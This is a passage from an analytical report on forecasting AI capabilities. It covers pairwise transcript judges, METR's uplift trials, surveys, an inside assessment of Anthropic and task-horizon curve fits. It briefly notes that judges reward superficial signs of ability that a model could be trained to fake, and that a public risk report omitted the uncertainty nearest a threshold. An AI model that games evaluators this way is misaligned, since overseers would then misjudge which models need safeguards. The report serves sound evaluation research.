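- Embeddings, which turn each transcript into a list of numbers that represents its content.
- Absolute scoring, in which a language model reads one transcript and rates the ability behind it from 1 to 10.
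- Pairwise judging, in which a language model reads two correct transcripts for the same question and picks the one from the more capable model.

For pairwise judging, the study turned wins and losses into a distance on the ability scale:

$$\ln\frac{\text{wins} + 1}{\text{losses} + 1} = k\,(\theta_{\text{new}} - \theta_{\text{reference}})$$

The sensitivity $k$ measures how well the judge detects differences in ability. The researchers estimated it from comparisons between reference models of known ability. If $k$ is 0.5 and a new model wins 73 of 100 comparisons with a reference model, its ability is about 1.9 units above the reference model's. The final prediction is a weighted average of these estimates across reference models and benchmarks. The researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders, since language models can favor whichever text comes first.

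This table gives each method's mean squared error, the average of the squared distance between predicted and measured ability:

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Mathematics | Science | All fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (scores only) | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| Transcript features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Absolute scoring | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
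| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error 5.3-fold overall, though the typical error fell only a little over twofold, from about 1.2 units to 0.5. It was the only method that reliably beat the baseline across all fields once the researchers allowed for the uncertainty of its predictions. Its advantage was clearest in coding and cybersecurity, where agents take many actions.

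The baseline was also easy to beat. Perfect scores can't distinguish new models, so the baseline gave each of them the average ability of the previous half-year's models, which ignores progress. A forecaster could instead have assumed that average ability would rise in early 2026 by as much as it had in the half-year before. Based on the study's published ability estimates, this would have cut the baseline's error about eightfold in coding and fourfold in science. Pairwise judging cut it 15-fold in coding but less than twofold in science over the same period. The comparison is rough because the published estimates use all the questions, while the study's errors use only the harder ones. However, a trend gives every new model the same prediction, so it can't help decide which one needs stronger safeguards.

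The simulated benchmarks weren't fully saturated either, since weaker models failed some of the easy questions. When the researchers kept only questions that every model in the period had solved, the overall reduction in error fell from fivefold to twofold. In coding it was still about fivefold, but in science pairwise judging did slightly worse than the baseline, probably because short answers to easy science questions leave little to compare.

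The useful information was spread throughout the transcripts. In mathematics and coding, removing any third of every transcript did not significantly increase the error. In cybersecurity, removing the last third had the largest effect, adding 0.43 to the error. The type of content mattered more than its position. Without the models' written reasoning, the error rose three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. Without the record of tool use, it rose about fourfold in cybersecurity but stayed the same in coding. Removing the models' ordinary messages made no significant difference in any field.

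This matters because companies often hide the reasoning of their best models. The study therefore tried pairwise judging on coding transcripts from six closed models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with all reasoning removed. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six, so it still works to some extent without the reasoning, although outsiders have less information than the developer does.

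The judges also reward signs of ability that may be superficial. In one physics example, the judge preferred a long answer with a derivation to a short one that recalled the result. The long answer contained a false statement about the squares of two numbers, which the judge missed whichever answer it read first. The preference was still correct, because the long answer came from the stronger model. But a developer could train a model to write impressive derivations without making it any better at physics. More comparisons don't necessarily help, because they repeat the judge's biases. In one mathematics test, the predictions got worse as the study added questions. Pairwise judging cost only $55–105 for each half-year, much less than a person's wages for one 32-hour baseline.

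### The failure on the first reasoning models

When the study repeated its test on earlier periods, pairwise judging failed badly on mathematics in early 2025. The judges estimated the abilities of that period's three older, non-reasoning models well, with a mean squared error of 0.24. But they put the five reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low, for a mean squared error of 6.20. At a typical slope of 1, a gap of 2.5 units is the difference between a model that passes 20% of a set of questions and one that passes 75%. Averaged over all eight models, pairwise judging did worse than the baseline, which ignores the transcripts. The method based on transcript features had a mean squared error of 578, probably because it extrapolated from features such as length to models that wrote far more than any before them.

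When the researchers hid the reasoning from the judges, the error for reasoning models fell to 3.37, still far above that for the others, so the length of the reasoning wasn't the whole problem. A large gain in ability doesn't seem to be enough to break the method either, because in the main test its error didn't grow as new models moved further beyond the references. Probably the link between how a transcript looks and how capable the model that wrote it is had changed, and the judges had learned the old link.

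This is a serious weakness for prediction, because a warning would be most valuable for a new kind of model. A simple trend already does fairly well on models that resemble their predecessors. The error was also in the dangerous direction, and the usual checks would not have revealed it, because the researchers choose and calibrate each judge on reference models, and in late 2024 none of those was a reasoning model.

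Evaluators could guard against this without building a whole new benchmark by giving every new model a few questions much harder than the saturated ones. If the judges predict that a model will pass four of 20 hard questions and it passes 15, the evaluators know they can't trust the judges for that model.

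## Using evidence from real work in place of fixed tests

Evaluators learn more from fixed tasks when they use milestone scores and transcript judges, but someone still has to write the tasks. A more radical view is that evaluators should rely much less on fixed tasks and study what happens when people use AI in their work.

### The case against fixed suites

Part of the argument for using evidence from real work is that models can saturate fixed tests soon after they are built. OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores of 98% on the top tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. These scores leave almost no room to measure improvement in a successor. METR took ten months to extend its first test suite and described the extended suite as nearly saturated about a month later.

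Benchmark suites also measure the wrong thing. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that most benchmarks, including METR's, use tasks that are well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. Developers can also train models on tasks that a program can score. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success, which requires a quick and reliable check of each attempt. When Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress, the three measures that showed one were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where such checks are easy. Epoch warned that the acceleration might not extend to work that is harder to verify. If it doesn't, scores rise fastest where tests are easiest to write, and forecasters who extrapolate from those scores will overestimate progress on other work.

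Real work also has no maximum score. If AI makes a researcher twice as fast this year and four times as fast next year, the same measurement covers both. Some decisions already depend on speedups like these, including whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold for automated research.

### Trials with and without AI

An uplift study is an experiment that compares what people achieve with and without AI help. In early 2025, METR ran one with 16 experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers recorded how long the work took, and they took 19% longer with AI. The best models of the time could pass about half of test tasks that take people one to two hours, and there was no indication in those scores that the same tools would slow down experts working on code they knew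 well. This result is probably the best single piece of evidence for critics of fixed test suites.

METR then tried to repeat the experiment on a larger scale. Its second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks (METR, February 2026).

| Group | Effect of AI on task time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
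| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

By then AI had become useful enough to undermine the trial's design. The trial required developers to do about half their tasks without AI, and a growing share declined to take part on those terms. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 without it.

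In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, six of them take nine hours each and four take two hours each, so the total falls from 100 hours to 62, a saving of 38%. If she keeps the four tasks that AI speeds up most out of the trial, METR measures a saving of only 10%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so the hours they logged for any one task were a poor measure of the time it took. One developer completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI.

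METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called the method "now unreliable". By two of the four tests, it still failed fairly gracefully. METR found the problem by asking its participants, and the error has a likely direction, since missing enthusiasts and missing tasks both make the speed-up look too small. But the remaining results were hardly usable, because both late intervals include zero effect, so the trial couldn't even establish that AI helped.

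Even a flawless trial would have been out of date by the time METR reported on it, because better models had appeared. The report came about six months after the second trial began, and during those months the longest time horizon on METR's chart rose from 3.6 hours to about 12. Such trials may also become more expensive, because people now want to use AI for tasks that take longer and longer without it.

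One way around the refusals is to let every participant use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

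Nobody has to work without AI in this design, so nobody has a reason to hold tasks back. Evaluators could also chain the results from one generation of models to the next, much as an index links an old benchmark to a new one. But the pilot measures the gain over an older model, not the gain over no AI. It also uses a fixed task again. A script's running time is as well-defined and easy to verify as anything in METR's suite, and at some point the script can't be made any faster. The pilot is best seen as a new way to use a benchmark, with a person involved.

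### Surveys of the people who use AI

Surveys are a much cheaper way to gather evidence from real work. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and managers about what AI did for them, and it published the results in May. METR paid about 70% of them an average of $200 each, or roughly $49,000 in total.

The survey separated speed from value. Someone might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if the project never needed a dashboard, the gain in value is small. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR worded the question. With one wording, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

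These answers are probably too high. In the first developer trial, participants overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points, enough to mistake a slowdown for a speed-up. In the second trial's best result, tasks took 18% less time, which means developers worked about 1.2 times as fast, far short of three times. The survey respondents were not the trial's participants, and the trial missed many of the most promising tasks, so the true figure is probably somewhere in between. METR also looked closely at seven respondents who claimed gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions. It could see the public output of two of them and was confident that both were overstating their gains. It was somewhat suspicious of another two.

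Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may be mostly enthusiasts. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the earlier trial to distrust their impressions, possibly so much that their estimates are too low.

A survey is therefore likely to be wrong in a particular direction, but its answers don't reveal the error. The answers were mostly consistent with each other (METR removed only 3% of respondents), but people can be consistent and wrong. The error would matter less for a forecast if it stayed the same from year to year. METR wants to survey the same people again, which would show how their predictions compare with what they later report. It also recommends asking managers, who see the output of a whole team. These steps would not be enough to fix a survey as small and as leading as the one Anthropic used for Opus 4.6.

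Evaluators can also count what people produce. In July 2026, METR (2026) tried to infer from Anthropic's code output how much AI was helping the company's researchers. One version of the calculation, which allowed for AI speeding up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, gave a gain of 2.33 to 2.66 times. But METR listed several reasons new code might be worth less than old code. AI may use more than twice as many lines for the same function, and it may write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write before. Researchers may also produce code that adds nothing to the research, for example because they enjoy generating it. Anthropic's internal data could settle at least some of these questions, which is an argument for sending in an outside evaluator.

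### An outside assessment with inside access

In mid-August 2026, METR sent a team into Anthropic for eleven weeks, with work equivalent to about two and a half full-time jobs (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly for data analysis. METR calls its access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The access included data on training, computing power and unreleased models, as well as Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work.

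METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The project took about 27 person-weeks, and METR published a week after the fieldwork ended. That is much quicker than either developer trial, and the result was about models Anthropic was using at the time.

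The best-known evidence from inside a company, however, comes from benchmarks, so it has the same weaknesses as the fixed tests it was supposed to replace. METR measured the acceleration with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Lewis's objection that the index may not have equal units fully applies to these results.

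Inside access did add information that outsiders couldn't have worked out. Mowshowitz points out that the public models' scores alone could be read as a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos, but the unreleased models' scores make a sustained acceleration much harder to deny.

The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. As Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports, METR's tentative estimate is that AI help accounts for about 80% of it, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that a company whose researchers work faster will also buy more computing power to run their experiments. He uses a simple equation from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

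$$\text{progress} \propto (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

Anthropic would need about 3.5 times as much labor, human or AI, to double progress through labor alone. If research compute also doubled, twice the labor would be enough. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

The same equation may explain how AI could more than double the productivity of Anthropic's researchers while the company described its overall gain as "well short of" twofold. With research compute unchanged, METR's range of 2.33 to 2.66 would multiply progress by only 1.6 to 1.7. The source of the gain also matters because, as Cotra notes, a doubling that came from more compute wouldn't meet Anthropic's threshold.

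Readers can't settle the question from the published report, because much of the evidence is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence, so readers can at least tell where evidence is missing. But METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outsiders can't check whether they would have interpreted it differently.

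### Problems without a published answer

Another substitute is to give models problems with no published answer. A model can't have memorized the solution, evaluators don't have to pay for a human baseline, and mathematics has plenty of such problems. OpenAI used this kind of evidence in its announcement, citing both the benchmarks Astra had saturated and the long-standing open problems in mathematics it had helped solve.

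When a model helps solve an open problem, the success is hard to use as a measurement. Companies announce the problems their models solve but rarely the attempts that failed, so the announcement can look the same whether the model succeeded once in five tries or once in 5,000. Nobody knows how difficult an open problem is until someone solves it, since it may have stayed open because it is very hard or because few people tried. Saying that a model "helped" can also mean many things. And once the solution is public, evaluators can't learn much by giving the same problem to next year's model.

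First Proof, which a group of mathematicians posted in February 2026, deals with some of this. It consisted of ten questions from their own research that they had already answered but not published, and they kept the answers encrypted for a short time. Because the list was fixed in advance, failures count as well as successes, and the mathematicians could check the models' answers against their own proofs. Ten questions is a very small test, though. A model that solved five could have a true success rate on such questions of anywhere from 19% to 81%. The delay is only a matter of days, but expert mathematicians have to read any proofs that a computer can't check, and every round needs new questions.

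Mathematical problems are also among the most well-defined and verifiable tasks. Using them helps address the complaint that test suites can't keep up, but does little to address the complaint that they measure the wrong thing.

### How well scores match work

METR has tested that second complaint on its own tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) rated the longer tasks in the first suite on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task was novel, had limited resources or took place in a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar pace on both, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones.

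If the gap between tidy and messy work stays constant, a suite overstates what a model can do in practice, but the trend it gives forecasters is still right. The evidence for a constant gap is limited. The comparison used only tasks that a program could score, so even the messiest were tidy by the standards of an ordinary office. Its newest models dated from early 2025, before much of the training that worries Epoch. Kwa and colleagues didn't rule out that progress is meaningfully slower on the work a software engineer's job requires.

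They also ran agents on the changes to METR's own code that had taken contractors much longer than maintainers. The agents did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. A horizon therefore gives some indication of how a model compares with a newcomer to the project.

Passing the tests is also a lower standard than doing the job. In August 2025 METR graded Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changes to two open-source projects both automatically and by hand. The changes often passed the maintainers' tests, but the reviewers considered none of them ready to merge, because of problems like missing tests and poor code quality. A METR study in March 2026 found that many changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be merged. Rejection at this stage isn't final. Maintainers send back people's first drafts too, and an agent can respond to comments.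 Still, a pass rate on hidden tests is the share of changes that work, which is higher than the share that finish the job.

### Testing judgment

METR's November 2026 release added tasks that require judgment and are relevant to automating AI research. Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations, which METR researchers scored, and to score philosophical arguments. METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review story.

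In the same release, the models' horizons on checkable tasks had reached about a working week. The contrast supports the critics, since both kinds of ability matter for research and the headline number measures only one of them. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said that the results didn't surprise him and that much more work was needed.

However, a verdict such as "none was useful" warrants some caution. It comes through two news outlets, and like any pass mark that nobody reaches, it doesn't distinguish near misses from nonsense. The researchers' scores are more useful for forecasting, because a rise in the average could show that models were getting close before any of their designs became good enough to use.

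These tasks also depend on the taste of a few experts, who may change their standards as they get used to better work. METR could check for that by mixing old designs and human designs into each new batch without telling the graders which is which.

### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

The writer Ramez Naam goes furthest in claiming that benchmark scores have diverged from performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares horizons at 80% reliability derived from benchmarks with those from inside OpenAI and Google. He takes the company figures from an OpenAI post about research acceleration and the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

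Naam also compares the companies' figures with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. From these ratios, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is about 12 minutes and Google's about nine. The matching benchmark figures would be a little over six hours. (The larger ratios compare each company's model with the best model anywhere, so the smaller ones are the fair comparison.)

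The two sides measure different quantities. The benchmark figure is a model's score on the Epoch index converted into METR's units, not a measured horizon, and Ho and colleagues called this kind of conversion fairly speculative. There is some reason to think the figure is too high. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons to be four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, so 26.7 hours at 80% would mean roughly 107 to 160 hours at 50%, or about three to four working weeks. Recent models measured about one working week on METR's newest suite.

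The company figures differ from METR's in whose time they count and in what counts as a task. They may use the time an employee would need, whereas METR uses contractors' time. On METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders. Adjusting for that difference would reduce the ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7.

Then there are tasks that no model could complete, an objection Naam also takes up. In a test suite, evaluators try to remove these. At work, people ask for things that are vague, that depend on a file the agent can't open, or that they stop wanting halfway through. Suppose that a share $q$ of requests fail for such reasons, whatever their length, and that METR's curve describes the rest. The 80% horizon then shrinks by a factor of

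$$\left(\frac{0.2}{0.2 - q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This table uses $\beta = 0.6$, one of the slopes from the earlier examples:

| Share of requests that fail regardless | 80% horizon shrinks by | 50% horizon shrinks by |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 15% | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 17.5% | 32 times | 2.1 times |
| 20% | no horizon at all | 2.3 times |

If about one work request in six (17.5%) was bound to fail however able the model was, a model with exactly the ability its benchmark score suggests could have an 80% horizon 32 times shorter at work than on the benchmark. The 17.5% is not an estimate of the real share. But the 80% horizon is extremely sensitive to that share and the 50% horizon is not, so we would learn much more about the models themselves by comparing 50% horizons.

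Naam's ratios therefore can't show that METR's measurements are wrong by a factor of 33. But real work includes hopeless requests that an employer can't exclude, so the ratios do show how wrong it would be to assume that a benchmark's 80% horizon of six hours means an employee can hand over six-hour jobs and get four out of five back finished.

He also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart predict. A constant difference between insiders and contractors or a constant share of hopeless requests wouldn't cause this, because each would shorten every model's horizon by the same factor without changing the growth rate. Employees might be giving better models harder work of the same length, which would hold the measured horizon down while ability rose. Progress on real tasks might also be slower. Four months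 of data from one company can't distinguish these explanations, but if the gap between the internal and extrapolated horizons keeps growing, it will be evidence against the constant offset that Kwa and colleagues' messiness results suggested.

### Slow, hard to repeat and in developers' hands

Defenders of fixed suites reply that evidence from real work comes too late, can't be reproduced, and belongs to the companies it is about. On the first point the record is mixed:

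| Evidence | Work involved | From start to publication | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's second developer trial | 57 developers, over 800 tasks | About 6 months | Speed-up too small |
| METR's survey | 349 responses | About 3 months | Gains too large |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | About 27 person-weeks | About 12 weeks | Unknown |

A suite takes longer than that to build, but METR can then run a new model on it in a week or two. Nothing in the table is that fast, which matters when a developer wants to release a model next month. METR similarly describes benchmarks as standardized and easy to replicate but prone to overestimating what models do in real use.

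The more serious problem for forecasting is that these studies are hard to repeat under the same conditions. Between its two trials, METR changed its pool of developers, their pay and the AI tools, and the developers changed their habits. The shift from 19% slower to 18% faster therefore combines the effects of at least four changes. The ten developers who returned for the second trial provide the closest thing to a fair comparison, but they are a small sample. A fixed suite can give the same tasks to an old model and a new one. The November pilot can too, because it fixes the task and varies the model, which may be why it closely resembles a benchmark.

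None of these designs fully answers the objection that developers control the evidence. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ..." In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The threshold in Anthropic's policy is 2, so the public version omitted the uncertainty that mattered most for the decision.

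An outsider with access caught this, which counts in favor of such assessments. But METR could do so because Anthropic gave it access, and Anthropic decided what the public could read. Naam could make his comparison only because OpenAI and Google chose to publish their internal figures, and he criticizes Anthropic for not releasing data of the same quality. A company that dislikes its results can stop publishing them, whereas anyone with access to a released model can run a public benchmark on it without the company's permission.

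## Whether success on short tasks predicts success on long ones

Evaluators could avoid much of the cost of long tasks if a model's results on one-hour tasks reliably predicted its results on 32-hour ones. Milestone scoring already depends on a similar prediction, since it estimates a model's success on a whole task from its results on the steps.

### A constant rate of failure

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed the simplest possible link between short tasks and long ones. In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Radioactive atoms decay by the same rule, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon $h$. Its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

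$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

An agent with a two-hour horizon would pass half of all two-hour tasks, a quarter of four-hour tasks and an eighth of six-hour tasks. Ord attributes this to long tasks being chains of steps in which one failed step ruins the whole. A four-hour task is then like two two-hour tasks in a row, so an agent with an even chance at each has a 25% chance of finishing both.

To find the 80% horizon, set $P(t)$ to 0.8 and take logarithms:

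$$t = h \times \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32\,h$$

The same calculation puts the 90% horizon at about a seventh of the 50% horizon and the 99% horizon at about a seventieth.

If Ord's rule were right, evaluators would hardly need long tasks. For example, a model that passes 80% of one-hour tasks would pass $0.8^8$, or 17%, of eight-hour tasks. The best model when Ord wrote was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The ratio of the second to the first is 0.25, which he considered close enough to the 0.32 his rule predicts, given the noise in the data.

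### GPT-5 and the end of the constant rate

GPT-5 fits Ord's rule less well. Its 50% horizon on METR's first suite was 2 hours 17 minutes, so the rule predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes. METR's figure was 25 minutes, according to the forum user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. For tasks of that length, the rule predicts a 12% failure rate, while METR's curve gives 20%.

This is a weaker test than it looks, because METR doesn't measure the 80% horizon separately. It fits one curve with two parameters to all the results, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon, as METR explained in a January 2026 note on the method's limits. Until March 2026, METR also mistakenly applied a penalty in the fitting that made every curve too shallow and generally lowered 80% horizons, according to its note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*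 (2026). The 25-minute figure dates from before the correction. In the same note, METR found that other reasonable curves raise the 80% horizons of recent models by up to 100%, more than enough to close the gap for GPT-5.

Better evidence came from looking at many models at once. Gus Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows the failure rate to change during a task:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

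With $\kappa = 1$, this is Ord's rule. With $\kappa$ below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. Ord withdrew his hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. He wrote that the better fit alone wouldn't have persuaded him, since an extra parameter always improves a curve's fit, but that he was persuaded because $\kappa$ was below 1 for every model.

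Hamilton's curve fits about as well as METR's, and each was better for seven models. The next table shows both curves for GPT-5, with slopes chosen to match its two published horizons, and includes Ord's rule for comparison.

| Task length | Constant rate | Weibull (κ = 0.67) | METR's curve (β = 0.81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 97% | 93% | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
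| 8 hours | 9% | 20% | 26% |
| 32 hours | 0.006% | 1.8% | 10% |

The last two columns are nearly the same for tasks of up to a couple of hours, but METR's curve predicts almost six times as many successes on 32-hour tasks. Hamilton estimates that telling such curves apart with short, easy tasks could take more than 10,000 of them. A hundred 32-hour tasks would probably be enough, since METR's curve predicts about ten passes and the other about two, but having one person complete each task as a baseline would take 3,200 hours.

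### Why a model keeps passing the same tasks

Neither curve explains why GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third. If its chance of success depended only on task length, it would have been near 50% on each of these tasks, and all six runs would have had the same result on at most 7% of them. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's whole dataset. All of an AI model's runs on a task had the same result 83% of the time, whereas a statistical model based on task length and independent runs predicted about 60%.

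The likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in how hard they are for a model. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his original paper, noting that if each task has its own constant failure rate, the average success rate over many tasks falls more slowly than it would under any single constant failure rate.

A hypothetical model might have a half-life of 30 minutes on half of all tasks, perhaps because they require a skill it lacks, and 16 hours on the other half. Its overall 50% horizon would be 111 minutes and its 80% horizon 21 minutes, a ratio of 0.19, close to GPT-5's 0.18. On 111-minute tasks, it would pass 8% of its runs on the hard half and 92% on the easy half. With six runs per task, it would pass every run on 31% of these tasks, fail every run on 31%, and get mixed results on 38%, which is close to what METR saw.

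In this example the failure rate never changes within a task. Hamilton took the falling failure rate to mean that agents succeed by overcoming problems as they go. They may well do that too, but if it were the whole explanation, a model would still succeed on some runs and fail on others for most tasks near its horizon. The same doubt applies to his finding that $\kappa$ is about 0.37 for people, much lower than for models, because the human data combine people of different ability.

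Differences between tasks make it harder to predict performance on long tasks from performance on short ones. In the example, nearly all the successes on 32-hour tasks come from the easy kind, where the model's half-life is 16 hours. If a successor raised that half-life to 32 hours, the pass rate on 32-hour tasks would double from 12.5% to 25%. On 30-minute tasks of the easy kind, the failure rate would drop only from 2.1% to 1.1%, and an evaluator would need roughly 2,000 such tasks to detect the change reliably.

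### A flat stretch from two to 30 minutes

METR's curve also assumes that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty with item response theory, and accounted for the fact that similar tasks and repeated runs tend to give similar results. They fitted a spline, a flexible curve, between difficulty and the logarithm of human time instead of a straight line, and constrained it so that difficulty could not fall as human time increased.

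The spline is nearly flat from two to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. To check that this wasn't a quirk of the fit, they divided the task families into five groups, fitted the curve to four and predicted the fifth. The spline was more accurate than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, and the two methods nearly agree for the strongest models.

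This is a problem for the evenly spaced scale that Barnes wanted. Going from three minutes to 30 and from 30 minutes to five hours are both tenfold increases, or 3.3 doublings, but Nguyen and Fithian conclude that the first is much easier. A model that can do three-minute tasks already has most of the ability it needs to do 30-minute ones.

When Nguyen and Fithian plotted the models' estimated abilities without converting them into minutes, the points almost exactly matched METR's horizons after rescaling. Because METR assumed a straight line, its horizons seem to measure something close to ability, but with the wrong number of minutes attached in the middle of the range. Doublings of the horizon may therefore be fairly even steps in ability, leaving aside Lewis's objection to units of that kind, but "a horizon of four minutes" shouldn't be taken literally.

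Difficulty may also be flat across other ranges of task length that nobody has tested. Version 1.1 of METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no a priori reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same trend. If difficulty were flat between 40 and 200 hours, a small improvement could take a model from one-week jobs to five-week jobs, and a suite of shorter tasks would not reveal this in advance. Human time may also be a poor predictor of AI success outside software. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier studies that found only a weak link between the two in video understanding and in a broad range of economically relevant work.

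### Short tasks can distort a long horizon

Evaluators who include both short and long tasks still have to keep the short ones from skewing the result. In a March note, METR described an experiment in which it altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this only changed failures to passes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

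METR's curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks. If it predicts 99.9% success and the model manages only 90%, fitting those failures flattens the whole curve, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. A few careless errors on trivial tasks can therefore lengthen the estimated horizon. One remedy is to use the same slope for all models. Of the curves METR tried, those with a shared slope best predicted unseen results.

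Having only a few long tasks can also distort a horizon estimate. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, to about seven hours, when METR left out the public tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks.

### Errors that grow with length

Errors in the human times matter here if they differ between short and long tasks. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis that ErnestScribbler tried in November 2026, even though a shared error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

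The bias he couldn't test, from stronger people attempting the harder tasks, could have a larger effect. Suppose the contractors on eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those on 30-minute tasks. The 30-minute group would then need 16 hours for the long tasks, which puts those tasks five doublings above 30 minutes instead of four. If models took 20 months to progress from the short tasks to the long ones, the true doubling time would be four months, but METR would report five months.

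METR has a related concern that it may have misjudged the acceleration of progress in 2025, because the times for most of its longer tasks are estimates. Its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so a twofold error in the times for the longest tasks changes the long-run growth rate by only about 8%. But over the last three doublings, the same error would be a third of the measured progress.

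Some of the errors in METR's task length estimates are odd. *HCAST*, the largest part of METR's suite, contains a task with an easy version and a hard one. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, by the person who wrote that task, reports that METR's data list the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10. METR also thinks the estimates for most of its longest tasks are probably too high, because the highest values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Capping every task's estimated length at eight hours lowers recent 50% horizons by 10–15%.

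### What counts as one long task

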